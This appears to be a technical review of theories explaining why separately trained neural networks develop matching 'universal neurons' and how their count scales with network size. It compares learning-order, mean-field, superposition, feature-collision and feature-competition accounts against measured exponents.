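Waves with different frequencies have exactly zero correlation, and so do the outputs of two squared neurons with different frequencies, over all pairs of inputs. If one network uses only frequency 1 and another uses only frequency 2, their neurons belong to the same family, but no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

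Neurons with the same frequency can also differ in phase. If each neuron has the same weights for both inputs, as in He and colleagues' networks, and squares their sum, the correlation between two such neurons is

$$0.4+0.6\cos(2\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between their phases. It is 0.99 at 5 degrees, 0.4 at 45 degrees and −0.2 at 90 degrees.

Very wide networks are an exception. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons on arithmetic modulo 23, and its neurons covered all 11 frequencies, with phases spread almost evenly. With about 47 neurons per frequency, two such networks would have many pairs of neurons with correlations above 0.99. If the phases are random, about half of all neurons would be mutual best matches at any large width, so the scaling exponent would again be 1.

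Networks have this freedom because modular addition is highly symmetrical. Relabelling the numbers turns one frequency into another, and a phase can shift continuously without making the neuron worse. Morwani and colleagues also analyse sparse parity, which allows much less freedom. In this task, the answer depends on the product of a few inputs that are each 1 or −1. With two relevant inputs and squared activations, every active neuron in a maximum-margin network computes a multiple of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ or $(x_1-x_2)^2$, and the network needs both kinds. Two networks that reach this solution therefore have neurons that match exactly.

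Natural data are probably closer to the second case in this respect, since no relabelling of text turns a JavaScript feature into a medical one. Natural features also differ in strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) adds such differences to modular addition by encoding the numbers with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network then learns the waves one at a time, with plateaus in the loss between them. When features differ in strength, the order in which a network learns them can depend on the data and not only on the random initial weights.

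## From the order of learning to a count of learned features

If a network learns strong features before weak ones, we can ask how many it has learned after a given amount of training. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) come closest to an answer in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. They derive the times at which a network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns each of many features, and use these times to obtain power laws for the loss. They don't compare networks or count universal neurons, so linking their results to the scaling law for universal neurons is an inference. The inference works for a single network as it trains, but it fails for networks of different sizes trained on the same amount of data, unless width also changes how fast a network learns.

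### Many teacher neurons of unequal strength

The setting is a teacher-student model. The teacher has $P$ neurons:

$$f_*(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} a_p\,\sigma(v_p\cdot x).$$

The directions $v_p$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. For the scaling laws, the strengths $a_p$ fall with rank as $p^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1/2$. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, and $d$ must be far larger than $P$.

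The student has $m$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} |w_k|^2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{|w_k|}\right).$$

The length of a neuron's weight vector sets its output weight, so both layers train together. Training starts from very small random weights and uses one new example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

Learning feature $p$ lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $a_p^2$, so importance falls as $p^{-2\beta}$. The capacity-allocation model defines $\beta$ differently, with importance falling as $p^{-\beta}$. To compare the theories, let $b$ be the exponent with which importance falls, so that $b = 2\beta$ here and $b = \beta$ in the allocation model.

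The activation function $\sigma$ must be symmetric about zero and, over Gaussian inputs, uncorrelated with every linear or quadratic function. One example is the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is proportional to $z^4-6z^2+3$. ReLU doesn't meet this condition. In the earlier case of two ReLU neurons, both first turned towards the average of the teacher's directions and separated only later. Ren and colleagues' condition removes this shared pull towards the average, so they can treat the features almost independently.

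### When the student learns each feature

Consider one student neuron and one feature of strength $a$. Let $q$ be the squared cosine of the angle between their directions. With the fourth Hermite polynomial, while $q$ is small, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} \approx 8aq^2, \qquad q(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/q_0 - 8at}.$$

A random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically starts with $q_0$ near 0.001. If $a = 1$, the formula diverges at $t = 125$, which is when the neuron aligns with the feature. $q$ has only doubled to 0.002 after 50% of that time, and it reaches 0.01 after 90% and 0.1 after 99%. The neuron's length also stays tiny until its direction is right, so the loss barely changes and then drops suddenly.

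The time to learn feature $p$ is therefore

$$T_p \approx \frac{1}{8a_pq_0} \propto p^{\beta}.$$

With many features and many student neurons, several neurons could learn the same feature. Ren and colleagues prove that two effects prevent this. Small neurons hardly influence one another, and once one neuron has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error, so training stops pushing the other neurons toward it. A small initial lead is enough for one neuron to learn the feature first. In the example above, a second neuron that starts at 0.0009 instead of 0.001 has reached only about 0.009 when the first one finishes.

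Each learned feature therefore gets exactly one student neuron, and the unused neurons stay close to zero, so the number of specialised neurons equals the number of learned features. This is an advantage over early alignment in ReLU networks, which produces many duplicate neurons.

### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

Ren and colleagues use $\beta = 0.8$ in their simulations. With this value, the second feature takes 74% longer to learn than the first, so the first drops in the loss are easy to see. Feature 101 takes only 0.8% longer than feature 100, and learning it removes about 0.6% of the remaining loss.

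In general, going from one feature to the next increases training time by a fraction of about $\beta/p$ and reduces the remaining loss by a fraction of about $(2\beta-1)/p$. The ratio of these fractions doesn't depend on $p$, so a plot of loss against training time on logarithmic axes follows a line of slope $-(2\beta-1)/\beta$, or $-0.75$ for $\beta = 0.8$. The individual drops in loss are too small to notice.

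The theorem gives these laws, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| What limits the student | Remaining loss | With $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps $t$, at a fixed learning rate | $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$ | $t^{-0.75}$ |
| Examples $n$, with the learning rate chosen to suit $n$ | $n^{-(2\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$ | $n^{-0.375}$ |
| Width $m$ | $m^{-(2\beta-1)}$ | $m^{-0.6}$ |

The second row differs from the first because weaker features need a smaller learning rate to keep the randomness of individual examples from obscuring their signal. The number of steps needed to learn feature $p$ therefore grows as $p^{2\beta}$ instead of $p^{\beta}$.

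To test the theory, Ren and colleagues trained students of several widths on a teacher with 1,024 neurons and 2,048 input dimensions, using the exact average gradient rather than gradients from single examples. With the best width for each amount of compute, the loss fell roughly as compute to the power $-1/3$, as predicted. The measured slope was slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of features.

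### Counting the learned features

Inverting the formula for $T_p$ gives the number of features learned by time $t$:

$$\text{count} \approx \left(\frac{t}{T_1}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

up to a limit of about $m/\log m$ set by the student's width. Ren and colleagues use the same cutoff in their proof. It is also consistent with their loss curve, because the features beyond rank $p$ contribute a loss proportional to $p^{-(2\beta-1)}$, and substituting $p = t^{1/\beta}$ gives the first row of the table.

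Take two students, one wide enough to learn 100 features and the other wide enough for 1,000. With $\beta = 0.8$ and a teacher with an unlimited number of neurons, they progress as follows:

| Training time | Features learned, narrow student | Features learned, wide student | Remaining loss, narrow | Remaining loss, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | 1 | 1 | 56% | 56% |
| $10\,T_1$ | 17 | 17 | 13% | 13% |
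| $100\,T_1$ | 100 | 316 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| $1{,}000\,T_1$ | 100 | 1,000 | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Until the narrow student reaches its limit, the extra width makes almost no difference.

### From learned features to universal neurons

Suppose we train two students of the same width from different seeds. A student neuron that has learned a feature points almost exactly along the teacher's direction, so its correlation with its counterpart in the other student is close to 1.

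The two students don't learn the features in exactly the same order. If a student neuron starts at twice the usual $q_0$ for a feature, the student learns that feature as early as it would learn one twice as strong from the usual $q_0$. But the best starting values differ only by logarithmic factors, so the features that only one student has learned are mostly near the cutoff. The number of features both have learned should therefore grow with the same exponent as the number each has learned, apart from logarithmic corrections.

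Any simulation of this would need a minimum correlation for matches. The unused neurons keep nearly random directions, and their tiny size does not affect correlation. Without a minimum, mutual matching could pair up to about half of them by chance, as it does with independent random numbers.

For this setting, the theory explains why different networks learn the same features and why single neurons match. But the neurons match partly because of the setup. The teacher is a sum of neurons, so each feature has exactly the form that one student neuron can represent, and the data gives no advantage to spreading it over several. Features that a student hasn't learned are absent, whereas a real network can hold them in superposition.

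### Equal training, unequal counts

Dravid and colleagues' counts for the Pythia models are hard to reconcile with this inference. The larger models have more universal neurons, even though all of them trained on the same data. If the count depended only on how far each model had progressed through a common list of features, every Pythia model wide enough to avoid its limit would have the same number.

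In Ren and colleagues' theory, width does have a small effect on learning speed. A wider student has more random starting directions, so the best of them for each feature starts closer to it. By their formula for the fourth Hermite polynomial, learning speed grows as $(\log m)^2$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. Between 40 thousand and 2 million neurons, the range of the language models, learning speeds up by a factor of 1.9. With $\beta = 0.8$, the count of learned features would grow by a factor of 2.2, a scaling exponent of 0.2, whereas the measured count grows about tenfold.

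With very long training, each student reaches its limit of $m/\log m$ features, and the exponent over the same range is about 0.92, which is too high. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 lie between the two cases. This could happen if the small models had reached their limits and the large ones had not, but the curve would then bend from a slope of 0.92 to 0.2. If the bend came halfway along a six-point curve, a straight line would fit with an R² of about 0.91, whereas the reported values are around 0.99.

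Larger Pythia models do not see more data than smaller ones, so the measured exponent cannot be explained by assuming that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Under that assumption, the second row of the table of laws would imply a count that grows as $N^{1/(2\beta)}$, which is $N^{0.63}$ for $\beta = 0.8$, well within the measured range. This is also $N^{1/b}$, the law of the capacity-allocation model.

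Measurements during training also don't support the idea that time alone limits the count. For $\beta = 0.8$, the count should grow as the number of steps to the power 1.25 at a fixed learning rate, or 0.63 with a learning rate suited to the budget. In the GPT-2 checkpoints that Nandan and colleagues studied, the exponent was only about 0.23 at first and 0.07 later. A falling learning rate could explain some of this slowdown. If the models' width had limited the count instead, Ren and colleagues' theory would again predict an almost linear increase with size.

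### Do larger networks learn faster?

An explanation based on the order of learning could still work if larger networks learned much faster from the same data. To get a scaling exponent of 0.6, learning speed would have to grow with the number of neurons $N$ as $N^{0.6\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.8$ and a fixed learning rate, this is $N^{0.48}$, or a factor of 6.5 over the range of the language models. We could check this directly by comparing how early in training models of different sizes develop a neuron for the same feature.

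In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that size has such an effect. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks, such as comparing tokens by a hidden order, and controlled how often each task appeared. Larger models learned rarer tasks, and at the same task frequency they represented the relevant features sooner.

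Huang and colleagues attribute this to better retention. A small model learns a little from a rare example, but updates from other text undo the change before the next such example arrives. In one experiment, they added 100 examples of the comparison task every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in the task, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient that would improve the task. The similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches in a model with 20 million parameters, but it was close to zero in a model with 1 billion, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the larger model had learned about the task.

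If this is right, size helps most with rare features. The learning time $T_p$ would then rise less steeply with rank in larger networks, so a derivation couldn't just multiply all learning times by the same factor.

They looked for task features in directions of the hidden state but didn't check whether separately trained models had matching neurons, so their evidence doesn't yet supply the missing step. Some of the advantage of larger models may also be permanent. In Huang and colleagues' simplified linear model, the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ most useful features, which gives a scaling exponent of 1, and training narrow networks up to ten times longer didn't help them learn more. Training small language models for much longer would show how much of the difference in universal neurons between small and large models comes from slower learning and how much from a permanent limit.

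### The quantisation model

Ren and colleagues' picture closely resembles the quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues, who call the model's discrete skills quanta. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) describe Ren and colleagues' teacher neurons as acting like quanta.

In the simplest version of the model, the skill at rank $k$ is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to $k^{-b}$, and each use reduces the loss by the same amount. A network needs some minimum number of relevant examples to learn a skill, so with $D$ examples it learns the first $D^{1/b}$ skills, up to a constant factor. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the number learned in $S$ steps also grows as $S^{1/b}$. When network size is the limit, every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so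 the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of parameters.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was even or odd. Other input bits indicated which subtask applied, and some subtasks were much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. These were ReLU networks trained with Adam, so this pattern doesn't depend on Ren and colleagues' special activation functions. The results for different network sizes were noisier, perhaps because the initial weights influenced which subtasks a network learned. Any such influence would reduce the number of features shared by networks trained from different seeds.

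The quantisation model has the same difficulty with the Pythia models. Extra parameters don't add skills if data are the limit, but if parameters are the limit, the number of skills would grow about 300-fold over the range of the language models, while universal neurons increase only tenfold. A skill may involve many neurons, or none that match. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, which their model leaves out.

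Other theories keep discrete skills but change how quickly networks learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, and proposes a "Domino" model with a different exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. To predict how many features a network has learned by a given time, we therefore need to know how learning time depends on importance, as well as how the features rank by importance.

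### Is there a measured feature spectrum?

All these predictions depend on $b$. The closest thing to a measurement of it comes from Michaud and colleagues, who sorted a language model's behaviour into skills. They computed the gradient of the loss for each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients mean the model is using the same skill. Some groups were easy to interpret, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence.

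Between ranks 100 and 1,000, group size fell with an exponent of about 1.24. The quantisation model predicts 1.08, based on how loss falls with model size in the Pythia models. Michaud and colleagues put their measurement uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and some of their curves didn't look like clean power laws. The group sizes also reflect only frequency, which is one part of importance.

Cagnetta and colleagues measure properties of text more directly, starting from two power laws. The correlation between two tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\delta}$ (they write $\beta$ for this exponent). The gap between the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, and its final value shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$.

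With $D$ tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance that grows as $D^{1/(2\delta)}$. If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss falls as

$$D^{-\gamma/(2\delta)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values were $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\delta = 0.88$, which give a predicted loss exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia text, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the trained models, without any parameters fitted to the loss curves. The models were large enough that only data limited them, and the useful distances reached only a few tens of tokens.

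This is a stronger test than most theories of scaling have passed, but the two exponents don't provide a feature spectrum. They describe how far back in the text useful information lies, but not how many features a model needs to use that information, how important each feature is, or whether it gets its own neuron.

We can still ask what spectrum would produce the same loss exponent under the quantisation model, where the loss falls with data as $D^{-(b-1)/b}$. The last column below shows the scaling exponent $1/b$ that the capacity-allocation model would then predict for universal neurons:

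| Basis for the estimate | $b$ | $1/b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against model size in Pythia | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Sizes of gradient groups | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Loss against data, TinyStories | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| Loss against data, Wikipedia text | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| Measured counts of universal neurons | 1.4–2.0 | 0.5–0.7 |

Only the second row comes from an attempt to measure a spectrum. The other estimates of $b$ assume that a particular model is correct. Even so, the first four estimates all suggest a flatter spectrum than the universal neurons require. The uncertainty in the gradient groups allows $b = 1.44$, which would give a scaling exponent of 0.69, just inside the measured range.

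A derivation that uses the same spectrum for the loss and for universal neurons would have to explain this gap. One possibility is that features further down the ranking are less likely to get their own neurons, so the number of features that do grows more slowly than the number a network learns.

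## Why most neurons stay unshared

Several of the theories so far predict too many matched neurons in large networks. In early alignment and in very wide modular-addition networks, the number of matched neurons grows in proportion to width, so the matched fraction stays constant. In real models, that fraction falls to about a fifth when the number of neurons grows 50-fold. A derivation therefore needs a mechanism that makes neurons less likely to be shared in larger networks. The standard theory of infinitely wide networks has no such mechanism, so we can use it as a baseline.

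### Neurons as independent draws

The mean-field limit describes networks whose output is an average over a very large number of neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

When $N$ is large, no single neuron has much effect on the output. Each one responds to an error signal that depends only on the distribution of all the neurons, much as a particle in a gas responds to the average force from the others. As $N$ goes to infinity, the neurons move independently of one another. Their distribution depends on the data, the distribution of initial weights and how long training has lasted. Training with a new random seed draws new neurons from the same distribution.

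*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses this independence to compare two networks with one hidden layer, trained separately by SGD for the same time. If the networks are wide enough and the SGD steps are small enough, one can reorder the second network's neurons so that each has weights close to those of its counterpart in the first. Averaging the two networks' weights then gives a network whose output is close to the average of their outputs.

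The theorem doesn't count mutual best matches, but we can infer what the limit implies for them. The average squared difference between two neurons' standardised activations is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation, so a neuron's best match is also its nearest neighbour. Oron, Dekel and colleagues (2016), in *Best-Buddies Similarity*, studied mutual nearest neighbours as a way to find objects in images. For two equally large samples of points on a line, they prove that the expected share of points with a mutual partner approaches

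$$\frac12-\frac14\chi^2,$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the two underlying distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.

The same calculation works in more dimensions if the points are dense enough. Take a neuron in network A, and let $\lambda$ be the number of neurons one would expect to find closer to it than its nearest neighbour in B. This number varies from neuron to neuron with density $e^{-\lambda}$. The neighbour's own best match is the original neuron if no other neuron in A is closer, which has probability $e^{-\lambda}$. The overall chance of a mutual match is therefore

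$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac12.$$

Half the neurons match at any large width, so their number scales with an exponent of 1. Different training data or architectures would lower the matching fraction but not the exponent. For example, if only half of each network's neurons come from a distribution the two networks share, a quarter of all neurons match. The fraction would fall with size only if the overlap between the two networks' distributions shrank as the networks grew.

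A rule that requires a minimum correlation makes the conflict worse. Neurons in a wider network fill the same distribution more densely, so each one's nearest neighbour is closer and more pairs reach the minimum.

However, this inference holds only if there are enough neurons to fill the distribution, and untrained networks can fail this condition. Their neurons have independent random weights, yet Dravid and colleagues found very few matches between them. A random neuron can point in any direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it usually has no close counterpart in another network.

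Extra width helps very slowly when neurons vary in many independent ways. With $N$ neurons that vary in $d$ independent ways, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. Ten times as many neurons reduce it by 90% for $d=1$, by 21% for $d=10$ and by only 2% for $d=100$. Consistent with this, *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity* finds that the effective dimension of the weights is related to how well one can average two networks trained on handwritten digits.

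Training might therefore produce universal neurons by confining some neurons to a small family of directions while leaving others spread over a large one. This would explain why many neurons stay unshared at a given size. It wouldn't explain why the share of universal neurons declines with size, because drawing more neurons from a fixed distribution eventually raises that share towards one half.

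### How close real networks come to the limit

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks of practical width behave like infinitely wide ones. They trained image classifiers and language models at a range of widths and compared their losses, predictions and internal activations throughout training.

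The width at which networks became consistent depended on the task:

| Task | Width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | about 128 | one pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet, larger images | about 512 | four passes |
| Wikitext-103, text | about 4,000 | one pass |

Width is the number of channels in each layer of an image classifier, or the length of the hidden state in a transformer, where each MLP layer has four times as many neurons. On the harder tasks, all but the narrowest networks agreed early in training, and the narrower ones then fell behind. Wider networks followed the limit for longer. GPT-2 medium has a width of 1,024 and was trained on a far larger dataset than Wikitext-103, so we shouldn't expect it to have stayed close to the limit until the end of training.

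The deviations had two causes. Networks with different seeds learned slightly different functions, and averaging their outputs removed this variation. But even the average of many narrow networks performed worse than one wide network. This remaining gap, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width, was the larger of the two effects in narrow networks. Width therefore changes what a network learns, as well as how accurately a finite number of neurons represents it. The share of universal neurons could then fall as $N$ grows, because the distribution of neurons can change with $N$.

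Vyas and colleagues also found that, after training, the values entering the activation functions had similar distributions in networks of different widths. This doesn't show that individual neurons match, because two neurons can take the same values equally often but on different inputs.

The results also depend on how the initial weights and learning rates change with width. Vyas and colleagues used a scaling that lets hidden neurons keep learning features however wide the network becomes. Under the standard scaling, training becomes lazy in the infinitely wide limit, meaning that each neuron's weights barely change. A larger network could then have a smaller share of universal neurons because fewer of its neurons have changed much. This could explain the decline, but it doesn't predict a particular exponent or explain why the neurons that do match become more selective. One could test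 it by measuring how far neurons move from their initial weights in models of different sizes.

### Features that collide by chance

Neurons in different networks can also fail to match because each network combines different features in the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues found that random initial weights can cause several features to share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

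*What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents such collisions as a second cause of polysemantic neurons that can operate alongside the first, a shortage of neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports the mathematical result that a constant fraction of the initial collisions end in polysemantic neurons. Collisions probably persist most easily between features that rarely occur together, since sharing a neuron then adds little to the loss and training puts little pressure on them to separate.

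To see what this implies for scaling, suppose that each of $n$ features lands in one of $m$ neurons at random and stays there. A given feature is alone if the other $n-1$ all land elsewhere, so the expected number of features with their own neuron is

$$n\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{n-1} \approx n\,e^{-n/m}.$$

A feature produces a cleanly matched pair only if it has a neuron to itself in both networks. Since collisions in the two networks are independent, the expected number of such features is $n\,e^{-2n/m}$.

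| Features per neuron, $n/m$ | Neurons with exactly one feature | Neurons whose feature is alone in both networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 18% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 27% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.7% |

If the number of features per neuron stays fixed, these percentages stay fixed too, so the count is linear in $m$. The same is true if only a constant fraction of collisions survive. Random collisions can therefore explain why most neurons are unshared, but not why their share grows.

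The share of matched neurons does fall if features become more numerous relative to neurons. Let the number of features grow as $m^g$. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the count is then

$$g - 2(g-1)\frac{n}{m}.$$

With $g=1.1$ and two features per neuron in the smallest network, a 50-fold increase in neurons lowers the slope from 0.70 to 0.51 and raises the number of features per neuron to about 3. The slope stays within the measured range, and the curve bends only gently.

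But this agreement is sensitive to the parameter values. Starting from one feature per neuron gives slopes of 0.90 to 0.80. With $g=1.2$ and two features per neuron at the start, the slope falls from 0.40 to −0.55, so the largest networks would have fewer matched neurons than medium-sized ones. It would be surprising if language and vision models all happened to have values that produce the agreement.

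Random collisions also treat all features alike, so they don't explain why larger models have more selective universal neurons or more neurons for code and mathematics. When there are more features than neurons, the calculation goes beyond Lecomte and colleagues' setting. Some sharing is then unavoidable, and training may group features systematically.

### Packing features into the hidden state

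Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied what happens when features greatly outnumber dimensions. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with $n$ features and $m$ dimensions. Feature $i$ was active with probability $p_i$, and on average one feature was active at a time. In most experiments, $p_i$ fell with the feature's rank $i$ as $i^{-\alpha}$. In one set of experiments, they compressed 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions.

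Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition in these experiments. Positive weight decay shrinks the vectors that represent features, so the network drops the rarer ones. Negative weight decay pulls the length of every vector towards 1, so the network represents nearly all the features.

With weak superposition, the network represented roughly the $m$ most frequent features and ignored the rest. The loss came from the ignored features and, for $\alpha>1$, fell roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. With strong superposition, the loss came from interference between features. When many vectors of length 1 share $m$ dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is about $1/m$, and the loss also fell as about $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. For steep spectra, the loss fell faster, roughly as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$.

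The number of strongly represented features, those whose vectors were longer than 1, was about $m^2/2$ until it reached $n$. With $m = 39$ dimensions, that is about 760 features sharing 39 coordinates. If all $n = 1{,}000$ features are equally frequent and each coordinate mixes them at random, coordinates in two separately trained networks typically have a correlation of about 0.03.

Liu and colleagues then examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, the same families in which Dravid and colleagues counted universal neurons. They treated tokens as features and measured the overlaps between the vectors that the models use to predict them. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. These results suggest that language models use strong superposition in their output layer, but they don't directly show how features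 share MLP neurons.

Liu and colleagues analysed networks after training, so their theory doesn't explain how training produces such an arrangement. They say they haven't solved the toy model rigorously or studied how the loss depends on training steps. With strong superposition, studying this dependence would require tracking how the angles between features change. As in the original toy model, nothing makes the features line up with coordinates.

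Still, their work suggests another possible limit on universal neurons. An MLP neuron reads its feature from the hidden state, which has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If clean neurons need features with nearly perpendicular directions, and those directions stay the same throughout the network, the number of distinct clean neurons might grow in proportion to $m$.

Comparing this with the measured exponent requires knowing how $m$ grows with the number of neurons. A transformer with $\ell$ layers has a number of parameters roughly proportional to $m^2\ell$ and a number of neurons proportional to $m\ell$. Liu and colleagues estimate that parameters grow as $m^{2.52}$ in the Chinchilla family of language models. Neurons therefore grow as $m^{1.52}$, and a count proportional to $m$ would have an exponent of $1/1.52\approx0.66$. In Dravid and colleagues' language models, parameters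 grow about 300-fold and neurons 50-fold, so $m$ grows about sixfold. This gives an exponent of 0.46, just below the measured range.

Nobody has shown that universal neurons are limited in this way, and the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, an exponent near 0.6 could reflect the shape of the models rather than the importance of their features. Under this explanation, the exponent would be 1 if width varied while depth stayed fixed.

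### Competition between common and rare features

Huang and colleagues come closer to describing training. Their simplified linear network learns a mixture of 32 tasks and keeps the $N$ most useful features. They define a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength within that task.

The ranking by utility determines the best possible end state, but Huang and colleagues also analyse whether a rare feature can survive training. Suppose that a network of width $N$ has already learned its common tasks and then learns a small amount $\varepsilon$ of a rare feature. To a first approximation, their gradient flow gives

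$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = 2(u-\mu_N)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the utility of the rare feature and $\mu_N$ is that of the weakest common feature the network retains. The rare feature grows if its utility is higher and fades if it is lower.

For example, let the common features have utilities $1, \tfrac14, \tfrac19, \tfrac1{16}$ and so on, and the rare feature a utility of 0.03. A network of width 5 keeps the first five common features, the weakest of which has a utility of 0.04, so it loses the rare feature. At width 6, the sixth common feature would have a utility of only 0.028, so the rare feature takes its place.

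While the rare task is absent, $u$ is effectively zero and the feature fades at a rate of $2\mu_N$. With these utilities, it loses half its strength in about 9 units of time at width 5 and about 870 at width 50, roughly a hundred times as long.

Huang and colleagues tested retention by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then including enough examples in one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost most of what they had learned before the task appeared again, while wider ones built on it. Their language models also learned the artificial comparison task less well when its examples came in large groups every 100 batches than when the same number of examples was spread evenly.

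They also prove an upper limit on the gradient from common tasks. The limit depends on how much of those tasks the network has yet to learn, so it is lower for wider networks, which can learn more of them. But the actual gradient can be much smaller than the limit, and it is zero once a network of any width has found its best solution for the common tasks. In this linear model, forgetting happens because the common tasks pull the network back whenever the rare task moves it away from that solution.

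This analysis covers gradient updates as well as their end state, but only for small changes around a solution the network has already found. It doesn't give the number of universal neurons, because the loss and the network's evolution depend only on which $N$-dimensional space the network uses, not on the individual neurons.

Explaining the falling share would require a similar analysis for neurons with an activation function. It would have to show when a feature can displace the others in a neuron, and whether the displaced features make other neurons more crowded. If making room for each new clean neuron becomes harder as the network grows, the number of clean neurons could grow sublinearly.

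### What each account predicts for the exponent

The accounts' exponents describe different quantities, so not all of them directly predict how the number of universal neurons scales. To apply the last three rows to universal neurons, one would also have to show that the features get their own neurons.

| Account | What it counts | Exponent in the number of neurons | Does it follow training? |
|---|---|---|---|
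| Mean-field limit | Mutual best matches | 1 | Yes |
| Chance collisions, fixed features per neuron | Features alone in both networks | 1 | From initial collisions |
| Chance collisions, features growing as $m^{1.1}$ | Features alone in both networks | 0.70 falling to 0.51, from two features per neuron | From initial collisions |
| Weak superposition | Represented features | 1 at fixed depth, about 0.66 for Chinchilla's proportions | No |
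| Strong superposition | Strongly represented features | 2 at fixed depth, about 1.3 for Chinchilla's proportions | No |
| Competition by utility | Retained features | 1 | Near a solution |

The measured exponents are 0.5 to 0.7. The allocation optimum gives $1/\beta$, and recovery times give about 0.2 or 0.92, depending on whether training time or width is the limit.

The two rows that come close to the measurements depend on the number of features per neuron and the balance between width and depth, both of which can vary independently of the feature spectrum. A derivation based on feature importance would therefore be more convincing if it also predicted how the number of universal neurons changes when depth and width vary separately. None of the accounts that model training gives an exponent in the measured range without assuming how fast the number of features grows.

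## Regularisers and objectives that change how neurons are organised

Researchers can change how a network divides features among its neurons by adding a penalty, injecting noise or restricting the weights. A derivation of the scaling law should predict the results of these interventions. An intervention can make neurons sparser (active on fewer inputs), more selective, or more alike across networks, and these effects are easy to confuse. For example, a neuron active on 2% of inputs could respond to one feature or to twenty rare ones, and selective neurons in different networks may respond to different features.

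### Weight decay

Early alignment requires very small initial weights. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, show how weight decay can bring neurons together even when larger weights lead to lazy training at first. Their network has a single input $x$ and computes

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\text{ReLU}(w_kx+b_k).$$

Training follows gradient flow on the mean squared error plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k(a_k^2+w_k^2+b_k^2)$.

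For one neuron, let $r$ be the length of its input weights $(w,b)$ and $\theta$ their angle. Let $e_i$ be the network's prediction minus the target on example $i$ of $n$. Training depends on the function

$$q(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e_i\,\text{ReLU}(x_i\cos\theta+\sin\theta),$$

which is negative if a neuron pointing in direction $\theta$ responds mainly where the prediction is too low. The neuron then obeys

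$$\frac{da}{dt}=-2rq-\lambda a,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=-2aq-\lambda r,\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{2a}{r}\,q'(\theta).$$

Weight decay shrinks $a$ and $r$ but doesn't appear in the equation for the angle, so it can turn a neuron only indirectly, by changing the errors and the neuron's size. Xu and colleagues divide this process into three stages.

In the first stage, the network fits the data quickly while its neurons hardly turn. As in the theories of grokking, weight decay prevents a perfect fit. The remaining error is about

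$$e=-\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

where $y$ contains the targets and $K$ is the neural tangent kernel.

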